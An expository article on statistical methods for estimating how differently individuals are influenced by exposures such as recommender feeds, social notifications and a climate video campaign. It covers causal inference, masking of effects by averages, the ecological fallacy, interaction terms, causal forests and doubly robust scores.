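# Differences in Susceptibility to Influence and the Estimation of Individual Preference Change

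## What an average effect can hide

The same campaign advertisement, video feed or chatbot conversation can greatly change what one person wants, believes or does and have little effect on another. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists study these differences partly to learn what a system does to its users, and partly to find the users it affects most, who may be few or very young. Most studies, though, report only the average effect across a whole population, which can be close to zero even when a small group changes a lot.

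A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants or values between two times. *Susceptibility* is how much a given exposure changes a particular person. An exposure can be anything from one leaflet to a year of daily use. *Preference dynamics* are the rule that determines a person's later preferences from their current ones and what they see next.

### Preferences as a state that changes

Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, commonly store each viewer's tastes as a list of numbers, which the software estimates from past behaviour. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, object that standard designs treat those numbers as fixed, although the recommendations may themselves be changing them. They propose to model each user as a system with an internal state, x, that moves in steps:

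x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

Here u(t) is what the system shows the user at step t, w(t) is everything else that happens to the user, and f is the update rule, which can differ between users. When x describes preferences, f is the preference dynamics. An observer can't see x directly, only behaviour such as clicks or viewing time, which depends on both x and what the system showed.

Dean and colleagues give a toy case in which the state is a viewer's attention span. After each video, the new attention span equals half the old one plus the quality of the video, and viewing time equals attention span multiplied by quality. If quality stays at 1, attention settles at 2. If a second viewer carried over 90% of their attention instead of 50%, their attention would settle at 10 on the same videos. Yet raising the quality of a single video by one unit would add one unit to either viewer's next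 attention span. An experiment that stopped after one video would make the two look equally susceptible, because the difference between them builds up only over repeated videos.

Dean and colleagues contrast models of this kind, which follow individuals, with population-level models, which describe how a system shifts the distribution of users. A population-level model can describe the new distribution correctly without identifying which users changed.

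### Individual, average and conditional average effects

The effect of an exposure on a person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the outcome is how strongly a woman will want to follow political news a month from now, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her score will be Y(1) if she uses a certain video feed during that month and Y(0) if she does not. These are her *potential outcomes*, and her *individual treatment effect* is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

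Suppose she starts the month at 50 and would end it at 60 with the feed or 55 without it. Her preference shift with the feed is 10 points, but 5 of those would have occurred anyway, perhaps because an election is near. The effect of the feed on her, and so her susceptibility to it, is 5 points. A before-and-after comparison measures this effect correctly only if her preference would have stayed at 50 without the feed.

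She either uses the feed that month or she doesn't, so only one of the two scores can ever be recorded. The other is a counterfactual. A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new operation. Her doctors see only the four years. The chapter credits Donald Rubin (1974) and Paul Holland (1986) with naming this problem "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

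Researchers can estimate the *average treatment effect*, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, without knowing both scores for anybody, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. If they randomly assign people to the feed, the mean score of those who got it minus the mean score of those who did not is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. This method does not work for the median individual effect or for the share of people whom the exposure moved by more than ten points.

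An effect can also be averaged over part of a population. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the main statistical frameworks, defines the *conditional average treatment effect* as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the average effect among people who share the measured characteristics x, such as being under 18. In a large enough randomised experiment, a researcher can estimate it by subtracting the average outcome of the untreated people in that group from the average outcome of the treated people. This is still an average, so it can hide large differences between the effects on two people with identical recorded characteristics.

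### Masking

*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents four graphs of individual effects, each with an average of 0.1. A reader who is given only the average from an experiment cannot tell which of the four patterns produced it. In one graph, everyone's effect is exactly 0.1. In another, the effects range from 0 to 0.2. A third has large effects in both directions that mostly cancel, and in the fourth nearly everyone has an effect of zero while a few people have very large ones.

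The same paper describes a doctor who was planning a drug trial and expected survival to rise by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so this average does not represent a moderate benefit to each one. Among 1,000 patients, 300 might live with or without the drug, 450 might die either way, and the drug might save the remaining 250. The drug could also save 350 patients and kill 100 who would otherwise have lived, which would raise survival by the same 25 points.

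For susceptibility to influence, the most important case is a large effect on a few people, which is hard to see in an average. Suppose an exposure moves 2% of people by one standard deviation (enough to take someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 84th percentile) and has no effect on the other 98%. The average effect is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 standard deviations, which most readers would regard as no effect.

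With n people in each arm of an experiment, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2/n) standard deviations. Gelman and colleagues use the common rule that 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, requires the effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, setting 2.8 × √(2/n) equal to 0.02 gives n = 2 × (2.8/0.02)², or 39,200 people per arm.

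If the researchers could recognise the susceptible 2% in advance, they would be looking for an effect of 1 instead of 0.02, which would require about 16 susceptible people per arm (2 × 2.8²). To find that many, they would need to recruit about 800 people per arm. In general, the required sample grows with the square of the group's rarity when researchers cannot identify its members, but only in proportion to its rarity when they can.

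Real markers are rarely so good. Suppose all the susceptible people are minors, and minors make up a tenth of users. Then one minor in five shifts, the conditional average effect among minors is 0.2, and the experiment needs 392 minors per arm, or 3,920 users of all ages. That is a tenth of the original requirement, but the researchers still would not know which minors had shifted, and four in five of the minors they had labelled as affected would be unaffected.

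Even the experiment with 39,200 people per arm would be of limited use, because its average effect of 0.02 would be the same if the exposure had nudged everybody by 0.02. The spread of scores helps very little in this example, because a 2% minority raises the standard deviation of the exposed arm by only about 1%, assuming that susceptibility is unrelated to where people start. If researchers do not know the marker beforehand, they have to look for differences in effect between groups, which Gelman and colleagues estimate requires 16 times the sample needed for a main effect "under some reasonable assumptions". The methods for finding subgroups in randomised experiments are largely attempts to make that search less wasteful.

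When individual effects cancel out, an average effect of exactly zero can hide a great deal of harm. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a test in which half of users click under the old version of a website and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. The *fraction negatively affected*, the share of people who end up worse off with the change than without it, could therefore be anything from 0 to 50%. Kallus proves that even unlimited experimental data can determine this fraction only in degenerate cases, where in every group the researchers can distinguish, everyone has the same outcome in at least one arm.

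What data can do is narrow the range. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, Kallus derives the tightest possible limits:

- The lower limit is E[max(−τ(X), 0)], where τ(X) is the conditional average effect in group X. It counts the net losses in groups that lose on average and ignores the groups that gain.
- The upper limit is E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))], where μ(X,0) and μ(X,1) are the shares of group X with the good outcome without and with the change. In no group can the number harmed exceed the number who would have done well before, or the number who do badly now.

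Suppose half of a website's users are young, and a click is the good outcome. If a new version of the site lowers the click rate from 60% to 40% among the young and raises it from 40% to 60% among the old, the overall rate stays at 50% and the average effect is zero. But the rates by age show that between 10% and 50% of users are worse off. If the rate is instead 90% among the young and 10% among the old in both versions, at most 10% of users are worse off. Measuring characteristics such as age can therefore prove that harm exists or show that it cannot be widespread, depending on whether they predict the change in the click rate or the click rate itself.

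Kallus assumes that everyone agrees which outcome is better, which is harder to justify when the outcome is a preference. A company can easily rank a user who keeps a subscription above one who cancels it, but a person who comes to care more about politics is not obviously better or worse off. A large individual effect shows that someone is susceptible, but deciding whether it harmed them requires a further judgement.

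### The ecological fallacy

Masking concerns what a correct average leaves out. A researcher can also go wrong by computing averages for several groups, seeing how they line up, and reading the pattern as a fact about persons. In 1950 the sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed with United States census data from 1930 how badly this can fail. He took everyone aged ten and over and correlated illiteracy with foreign birth and with race. He did this first across individuals, then across the percentages for the 48 states, and then across the percentages for nine large regions. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.)

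| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

On Robinson's counts, about 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the country. Yet states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mainly in states where schooling was good and the native-born could read. For race, the state-level correlation with illiteracy had the same sign as the individual one but was much larger, and it grew as Robinson merged states into bigger regions.

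His explanation uses a simple two-by-two table. In New England the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents among 6.7 million people. Those totals determine the percentages used in a regional correlation, but the number of people who were both Black and illiterate could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000. It was actually about 4,000. Group percentages come from the table's margins and the individual relation from its cells, so many different individual relations fit the same group data.

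Inferring facts about individuals from group data was later called the *ecological fallacy*, a phrase Robinson did not use. Some readers took his result as a reason to distrust all group-level data, which a Harvard Medical School news item on a reanalysis of his paper calls an overinterpretation. The reanalysts accepted his calculation. A state's schools and laws influence the people who live there, and a comparison of individuals that ignores where they live can miss that influence.

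The same reversal can happen with technology. Suppose a survey scores how much people want to spend time with friends. In town A, 20% of residents use a certain app. Non-users score 40 and users 50, so the town's mean is 42. In town B, 60% use the app. Non-users score 30 and users 40, so the mean is 36. Users score 10 points higher than non-users in each town, yet the town with more users has a mean 6 points lower. Someone with only the means and usage rates would draw a line through the two points and conclude that moving a town from no users to all users lowers its mean score by 15 points.

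The 10-point gap inside each town is better evidence about individuals, but it is not yet evidence about what the app does. A preference shift happens within one person, but the gap compares different people, and sociable people may be more likely to install the app.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Experienced typists are both fast and accurate, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more errors. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker to show that the relation between two variables across people can have the opposite sign from the relation within every one of them.

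The psychologist Peter Molenaar generalized the point using *ergodicity*, a concept from physics. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) represents all psychological data as a box with persons along one edge, variables along another and occasions along the third. A survey is a slice containing many persons on one occasion, while a long diary is a slice containing one person on many occasions. For normally distributed processes, the two slices have the same statistical structure if two conditions hold. The process must be stationary, so that its average level and its pattern of ups and downs do not change over time, and every person must follow exactly the same dynamic model. If either condition fails, Molenaar concludes, no lawful relation connects results from one slice with results from the other.

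Preference change can violate both conditions for ergodicity. A taste that drifts permanently is not stationary, though one that fluctuates around a steady level can be. People who differ in susceptibility do not follow the same model, so anyone who designs a study to measure those differences is already assuming that ergodicity fails.

Fisher and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters in practice, using six existing data sets in which the same people had given many readings each. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their feelings four times a day for about 30 days. The researchers computed each person's correlation between two feelings over time. They then rearranged the same data into cross-sections, each with one reading per person, and computed the correlation across people. Depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people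 and at 0.40, on average, within them. For fear and avoidance, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.23. Over all six data sets, the average correlations across and within people agreed in four of nine comparisons.

The correlations also varied widely from person to person. For fear and avoidance, their standard deviation was 0.23, as large as their average. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, a review article, notes that some participants showed no relation between the two and a few showed a negative one, meaning that they were more inclined to approach a situation when afraid.

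Fisher and colleagues put most weight on a different result, that correlations varied two to four times as much across individuals as across the cross-sections. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the cross-sections contain the same people and estimate roughly the same number, so their results differ mainly by chance. With 78 people and a correlation near 0.46, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09 across the cross-sections, and the observed value was 0.11. Critics made a similar objection in the journal, and Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia responded in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* by pointing to instability over time in the cross-sectional estimates. Chance explains much less of the spread among individuals. With about 130 readings per person, it would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 if the readings were independent, but the observed value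 was 0.23. The value was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one reading to the next.

Molenaar's conclusion is also too strong if read to mean that group data can never inform claims about individuals. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried reply to Fisher and colleagues that group and individual results can agree once an analysis accounts for how people differ. An invented example in Hamaker and Schuurman's *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025) fits their argument. A drink reduces everyone's anxiety equally, yet people who drink more are more anxious, because people differ in their average levels of both. Subtracting each person's own averages from their data removes the contradiction.

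Adolf and Fried add that randomly assigning who gets the exposure balances pre-existing differences between people across the arms, so the result applies to the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. A randomised experiment therefore guards against the mistake in the town example and against confusing people who were already sociable with people whom an app made sociable. It does not guard against masking, because the average person may resemble nobody in the study.

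To get closer to the individual, a researcher can switch the exposure on and off in random order over many days for one person, then compare that person's days with one another. The result is an average effect for that person, which is about as near to an individual treatment effect as data can come. Gelman and colleagues warn that such designs suffer from order effects, because what happened on earlier days influences later ones. If a week of exposure permanently changes what someone wants, the change persists on later days without the exposure, and the comparison will understate the effect or miss it. Person-by-person estimates are therefore most trustworthy for influences that wear off quickly.

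## Measuring who is more easily influenced in randomised experiments

When two friends start using the same product within a few days, one may have influenced the other. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, describe two other explanations that are hard to rule out from records of behaviour. People tend to befriend others who resemble them (*homophily*), and friends often see the same advertisements or experience the same local events. Someone can therefore look easily influenced only because they share their friends' tastes.

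### Randomising which friends receive a message

Aral and Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on Facebook with a commercial app for sharing opinions about films. Whenever someone used the app, for example to rate a film, it sent a notification to a random subset of that person's friends, with instructions for installing it. Over 44 days, 7,730 users generated 41,686 notifications. These users had 1.3 million friends, so at most about 3% received a notification. 976 friends installed the app.

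The experiment randomly selected which friends received a notification, so on average recipients and non-recipients were equally similar to the user and equally likely to have seen an advertisement for the app. If recipients installed the app more often, the notifications were the reason. When users choose whom to tell, they tend to pick friends who will listen. Automatic messages with fixed wording also removed this bias.

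To find out which friends were more susceptible, Aral and Walker modelled the *hazard*, the rate at which friends who did not yet have the app installed it at a given moment. For a friend j of an app user i, the model is:

hazard = λ₀(t) × exp( β_N·N + β₁·X_i + β₂·X_j + β_infl·N·X_i + β_susc·N·X_j )

Here λ₀(t) is the underlying rate at time t, N is the number of notifications that j has received from i, and X_i and X_j are their traits, such as age and sex. The coefficient β₂ measures how readily people with a trait install the app without prompting, and β_susc measures whether a notification has a larger effect on them. Without β₂, a group could look susceptible just because its members like films.

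Aral and Walker report that susceptibility fell with age. After a notification, people over 31, the oldest quarter, had an 18% lower hazard of installing the app than people who gave no age on their profile. Women were 12% less susceptible than men. People engaged to be married were 53% more susceptible than single people, and 117% more susceptible than people who gave no relationship status.

The paper's abstract calls married people the least susceptible to influence, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate has a p-value of 0.93, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93% of the time. For people whose status was "It's complicated", the paper gives the extra susceptibility as 111% in one passage and 35% in another. Several comparisons are with people who left a profile field blank, who may be unusual in other ways. The paper also gives no percentage directly comparing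 the susceptibility of under-18s, the youngest quarter, with that of adults.

The percentages are ratios of hazards, which can rank groups differently from the number of people whose behaviour changes. Suppose 10 in 10,000 men install the app unprompted and a notification doubles that to 20. Suppose also that 15 in 10,000 women install it unprompted and that their ratio is 12% smaller, so a notification multiplies their rate by 1.76, to about 26. Women would be less susceptible by the ratio, even though the notification produced about 11 extra installations among them and only 10 among the men. This could matter in the actual data, because Aral and Walker describe women as likely to adopt the app spontaneously.

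Aral and Walker then used the coefficients to calculate influence and susceptibility scores for 12 million Facebook users. They found that very influential people were rarely very susceptible and that highly susceptible people did not cluster together in the network. These scores are predictions from profile traits, so two engaged women of the same age receive the same scores even if they would respond differently. Aral and Walker caution that susceptibility may depend on the product, so someone who readily installs a film app after a friend's notification may be hard to influence in politics.

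### A climate campaign that seemed to backfire

Aral and Walker's scores combine separate contributions from age, sex and relationship status. Researchers can also use machine learning to search for combinations of traits, such as being both young and conservative, that predict a large effect. Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) did this in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, using data from a field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues.

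The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes the original design. Goldberg's team randomly chose ZIP codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and showed online videos about climate change there. The speakers, who included an evangelical scientist and a retired Air Force general, were meant to appeal to Republicans. After a month of advertising in the summer of 2019, the researchers surveyed 800 people in the treated ZIP codes and 800 in the others. Among Republicans, 40% of the treated group said global warming was happening, compared with 33% of the control group.

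Harinen and colleagues used 11 characteristics of the respondents, including party, ethnicity, age, political ideology and sex, to predict the campaign's effect on that answer. They coded "yes" as 1 and both "no" and "don't know" as 0, so a move from "yes" to "don't know" would count as a backfire. Their method, the *T-learner* (T for two), fits two models that predict the answer from the 11 characteristics, one using treated people and the other using untreated people. The predicted effect for any combination of characteristics is the treated model's prediction minus the untreated model's.

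To test the predictions, the researchers trained the models on 80% of a sample, predicted effects for the other 20%, and sorted those people into ten groups by predicted effect. They compared the actual answers of treated and untreated people within each group, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. In the group with the most negative predictions, belief in global warming was on average 45 percentage points lower among treated than untreated people. In the group with the most positive predictions, it was 64 points higher. People in the most negative group tended to be white and middle-aged, and those in the most positive group tended to be younger and non-white.

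Effects this large would be astonishing for a campaign that showed people about seven videos. For belief in global warming to be 64 percentage points higher among treated than untreated members of the top tenth, at most 36% of the untreated members could have believed in it. If exactly 36% did, every treated member would have to believe in it.

The test probably exaggerated the effects, because many people in the test sets were also in the training sets. Each of the 1,000 samples consisted of 1,600 draws with replacement from the original 1,600 respondents, so many people appeared more than once. Harinen and colleagues split each sample into training and test sets only after drawing it, so the chance that a person in the test set was also in the training set was 1 − (1 − 1/1600)^1280, or about 55%.

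Suppose a treated woman who answered "yes" is in both sets. Her copy in the training set raises the predicted effect for people like her, which pushes her towards the top group. Her "yes" then raises the observed effect in that group. An untreated woman who answered "yes" and is in both sets moves towards the bottom group and makes the effect there look more negative. Even if the videos had affected everyone equally, this duplication would tend to produce a positive group and a negative one. The published figures therefore do not show how well the model would predict the responses of new people.

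### Interaction terms and the factor of 16

Harinen and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions on all 1,600 people, which do not depend on the sorting. A regression can measure a difference in susceptibility with an *interaction term*, the product of exposure and a trait:

Y = a + b·T + c·X + d·T·X + error

T is 1 for people in the treated group and 0 for the rest, and X is 1 for people with the trait. The average effect of the exposure is b for people without the trait and b + d for people with it. The interaction coefficient d is therefore the difference between these two conditional average effects. β_susc in Aral and Walker's model is the same kind of term on a ratio scale.

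In the regression by ethnicity, the effect among white respondents was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The interaction for Black respondents was 23.1 points, so the effect among them was about 22 points. Effects by age can be calculated the same way, by adding the interaction to the baseline effect. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Age | Effect on belief (percentage points) | 95% interval |
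|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | +23.1 | 8 to 38 |
| 25–34 | +19.7 | 6 to 34 |
| 35–44 | +7.4 | −5 to 20 |
| 45–54 | −5.8 | −17 to 5 |
| 55–64 | −8.3 | −18 to 2 |
| 65 and over | +7.2 | −2 to 16 |

These results support a difference in effect between young and middle-aged people much better than they support a backfire. The interactions for people aged 45–54 and 55–64 have p-values of 0.002 and 0.001, but the intervals for the effects in those groups and among white respondents all include zero. Even the evidence for a difference is weaker than the p-values imply, because Harinen and colleagues chose age and ethnicity after their model had ranked them as important in the same data. They also don't describe any adjustment for randomising whole ZIP codes. Neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so 1,600 people in a limited number of areas provide less information than 1,600 people randomised individually.

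Interactions are hard to estimate even in a perfectly run experiment. Gelman and colleagues warn that estimating one may require 16 times the sample needed for a main effect, and Gelman (2023) sets out the short calculation behind this warning in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose N people are divided equally into two groups, half of each group gets the exposure, and outcomes have standard deviation σ.

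1. The average effect is a difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
2. The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It involves four means of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.
3. If the interaction is half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error.
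4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

The factor depends on how different the two groups are, as Gelman's examples with an average effect of 20 show.

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
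| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports the same pattern in sample sizes. When the main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

The required sample size also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If minors are a tenth of the sample and the interaction is still half the average effect, then by the same calculation researchers need about 44 times as many participants to detect the interaction as to detect the average effect. But if the exposure affects only the minors, the interaction is ten times the average effect, and researchers can detect it with about a ninth of the participants they need to detect the average effect.

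An experiment that is too small also exaggerates the differences it finds. In Gelman's example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. The interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are on average more than three times too large. Aral and Walker's differences of 12% by sex and 18% by age rest on only 976 installations, so they may also be too large.

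### False discoveries from many subgroups

If an exposure affects everyone equally, a test for a difference between two groups will still be significant 5% of the time at the usual threshold. With 11 independent tests, one for each characteristic in the climate data, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. With 55 independent tests, one for each pair of characteristics, it would be 94%. Real characteristics overlap, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the problem grows.

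A simple remedy is to adjust the p-values for the number of tests. *HTE I*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with seven comparisons of a treatment's effect between people with different political views. Two of the p-values were below 0.05 before adjustment, at 0.014 and 0.027. Adjustment raised them to 0.056 and 0.094, both above 0.05.

Readers can't adjust for tests they don't know about. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, speculates that many published interactions come from researchers whose main result failed and who then kept splitting their sample until something was significant. It also describes how researchers can go wrong without such a search, by concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the climate experiment, belief in global warming was 7 points higher with the videos among Republicans and 6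 points higher among Democrats. One of these effects could easily be significant and the other not, but a one-point gap is hardly evidence that Republicans were more susceptible.

Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to name their subgroups before a trial begins. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found that 76 of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals reported at least one subgroup analysis. They accept that choosing groups after seeing the results invites false discoveries, but object that fixing every group in advance prevents researchers from learning much of what a large data set could reveal. For example, researchers may not think to register the combination of traits that identifies the most susceptible people. They can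 instead search freely for subgroups in one part of the data and test what they find in another.

### Scores that stand in for individual effects

Searching for groups would be easy if every person's individual treatment effect were in the data. Statisticians can construct a substitute called the *doubly robust score*. *CATE meets ML* (2021), an overview of machine-learning methods for conditional average effects, gives it in this form:

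score = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + T·(Y − μ̂₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ̂₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))

μ̂₁(x) and μ̂₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without the exposure for people with traits x, and e(x) is the probability that such a person gets the exposure. The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The other terms correct it by the amount that the person's actual outcome differed from the prediction, with more weight if their assignment was unlikely.

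A Republican in the climate experiment might have a predicted chance of believing in global warming of 0.40 with the videos and 0.33 without, and a 0.5 chance of being in a treated area. If he is treated and answers "yes", his score is 0.07 + 0.60/0.5 = 1.27. If he is treated and answers "no", it is 0.07 − 0.40/0.5 = −0.73. Neither number is a plausible effect on one man, but if 40% of treated people like him answer "yes", their scores average 0.07, the correct effect for the group.

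The correction works even when the predictions are poor. If the model wrongly predicted 0.60 with the videos, scores would average −0.13 among treated people and 0.27 among untreated people, and the average of the two would still be 0.07. The method is called "doubly robust" because the average is accurate in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the exposure probabilities are correct. In a randomised experiment, the researchers know the probabilities because they set them.

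Averaging the scores within a group estimates the group's effect, and regressing the scores on traits estimates how the effect varies with them. Kennedy (2020), in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, recommends fitting the outcome predictions on one part of the data and running this regression on another. If both steps used the same data, an overfitted model could predict a person's outcome almost exactly, and the correction for prediction error would then be close to zero.

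### Causal forests and honest splitting

A *causal forest* is an algorithm that looks for groups with different effects by dividing people repeatedly according to their traits. grf-labs' *grf guide*, the manual for a widely used software package, describes the procedure, which runs as follows in a randomised experiment:

1. Predict each person's outcome from their traits, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. Subtract the probability of exposure from the person's actual exposure, coded as 1 or 0.
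2. Draw a random subsample. Among the possible ways of dividing it in two, such as under and over 25, pick the one that maximises n_L × n_R × (τ_L − τ_R)², where n_L and n_R are the sizes of the two groups and τ_L and τ_R their estimated effects. This favours groups that are large and respond differently.
3. Divide each of those groups in the same way until the groups are small. The result is a *tree*, and its final groups are called leaves.
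4. Repeat with many subsamples to grow many trees.
5. To estimate the effect for a new person, give each participant a weight according to how often the two land in the same leaf, and compare exposed with unexposed participants using those weights.

Step 2 can mislead in the same way as a search through subgroups. The algorithm tries many divisions and keeps the one with the largest apparent difference, which is often large partly by luck. To address this, Athey and Imbens (2015) proposed *honest* estimation in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. This method uses one part of the data to choose the groups and a separate part to estimate the effects within them, so luck in choosing a division does not carry over into the estimates. Wager and Athey (2015) extended the approach from single trees to forests in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects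 using Random Forests*.

Honesty can make predictions less accurate because it leaves less data for each step. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared honest and ordinary causal forests on 7,500 benchmark data sets. Where effects varied a lot and the data were good enough to detect the variation, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to predict effects with the same accuracy. They judged the forests by how accurately they predicted effects for individuals, which is what matters to a company deciding whom to show an advertisement. A researcher who wants to claim that a platform strongly affects 13-year-olds has more reason to accept some loss of accuracy to get an estimate that the search has not inflated.

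Hou and Fernández-Loría note that even in an honest forest, the same person can help to choose the groups in one tree and to estimate the effects in another. The forest's predictions therefore still need to be tested on people whose data were not used to make them.

### Sorting people by predicted effect

Chernozhukov and colleagues designed a test that works with any prediction method, such as a T-learner or a causal forest. They assume only that the predictions may put people in a useful order, not that the predictions are accurate.

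1. Randomly divide the participants into two halves.
2. In one half, train a model to predict the effect from people's traits, and then leave the model unchanged.
3. Use it to predict an effect for everyone in the other half, and sort them into groups, for example fifths, from the lowest prediction to the highest.
4. Within each group, estimate the effect by comparing people who got the exposure with people who did not. These are the *sorted group average treatment effects*.
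5. Compare the average age, sex and other traits of the most and least affected groups.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with many random divisions, and report the median estimates, confidence intervals and p-values, adjusted for the extra uncertainty that comes from dividing the data.

The last step matters because a single division can support the expected result by chance, and a researcher might be tempted to keep trying divisions until one does. If the actual effects rise from the lowest group to the highest, the traits help predict susceptibility. But as Imai and Li (2022) point out in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, the effects need not rise, so the model can fail the test. In the climate experiment, a comparable test would have divided the 1,600 respondents before any resampling and kept everyone from the same ZIP code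 in the same half.

*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) describes a related test that does not require choosing the number of groups. The test compares the average effect in the whole population with the average effect among the people with the highest predictions, first the top 1%, then the top 2% and so on. It then combines the differences into one number, which should be close to zero if the ranking is worthless.

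The *grf guide* applies this test to an experiment on financial education that covered about 17,000 students in 850 Brazilian high schools. The course raised financial proficiency by 0.3 standard deviations on average. A causal forest using 13 student traits predicted that the effect varied somewhat between students, but the test gave a p-value of 0.65, so it provided no evidence that the forest had ranked the students correctly.

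The guide then ranks the students by a single trait, an index of financial autonomy. Among the fifth of students with the lowest scores, the course raised proficiency by about 1.1 points more than the average effect of 4.35 points, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. This may be a real difference that the noisier forest ranking missed. But the guide chose the trait after the same data had suggested it mattered, so the result needs confirmation in other students.

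Sorting also works less well for very small groups. If only 2% of people were susceptible, even a perfect ranking would put them in the top tenth alongside people who were unaffected.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

All these methods depend on measured traits. Another approach looks for variation in effects without using any traits, by comparing how spread out the outcomes are in the two arms of an experiment. If an exposure added exactly 5 points to everyone's score, the scores would move up together and their variance would stay the same. In general, writing τ for the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0):

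Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2·Cov(Y(0), τ)

The last term is positive if people who would have scored high without the exposure respond more to it, and negative if they respond less. A difference in variance that is too large to be due to chance therefore shows that the exposure does not affect everyone equally. But the variances can be equal even when the effects differ, because an exposure that raises low scorers and lowers high scorers can change many people while leaving the overall spread the same.

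The standard deviations of scores with and without the exposure also limit how much the individual effects can vary. The standard deviation of the effects must lie between the difference of the two and their sum. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 without the exposure and 22 with it, that range is 2 to 42. The lower limit can rule out a uniform effect, but the range is usually too wide to show whether the effects vary modestly or enormously.

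Comparing variances adds no information when the outcome is yes-or-no, because the averages already determine them. If a share p of people answer "yes", the variance is p(1 − p). Among Republicans in the climate experiment, the variance was 0.22 without the videos and 0.24 with them because belief was 33% in one group and 40% in the other. Scales with a maximum score cause a milder version of the same problem. An exposure that pushes many people to the maximum reduces the spread, however much those people differ in susceptibility.

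### Traits that mark susceptibility without causing it

Goldberg's team could randomly assign the videos but not respondents' ages, so the experiment can show that the campaign had a larger effect on young respondents, but not that their youth was the reason. Young respondents may also have been less likely to be white, or less settled in their political views. Harinen and colleagues tested age and ethnicity in separate regressions, so their interaction terms cannot distinguish the effects of the two.

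Young people may also have seen more of the videos. According to Grist, an environmental news outlet, the campaign's software aimed the videos at conservatives whom a model placed in the middle of the range of climate beliefs. Two people in the same treated ZIP code could therefore have seen very different numbers of videos. The effect of living in a treated area depends both on how many videos a person saw and on their susceptibility, which is how strongly each video influenced them.

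A company deciding which users to protect can use age as a marker if it reliably predicts a large effect, whether or not age is the cause. Insurers can use postcodes in the same way. But age may not predict the effect in another country or on another app, where the young differ from the old in other ways. We also can't infer from the prediction that a susceptible 16-year-old will become less susceptible by 30.

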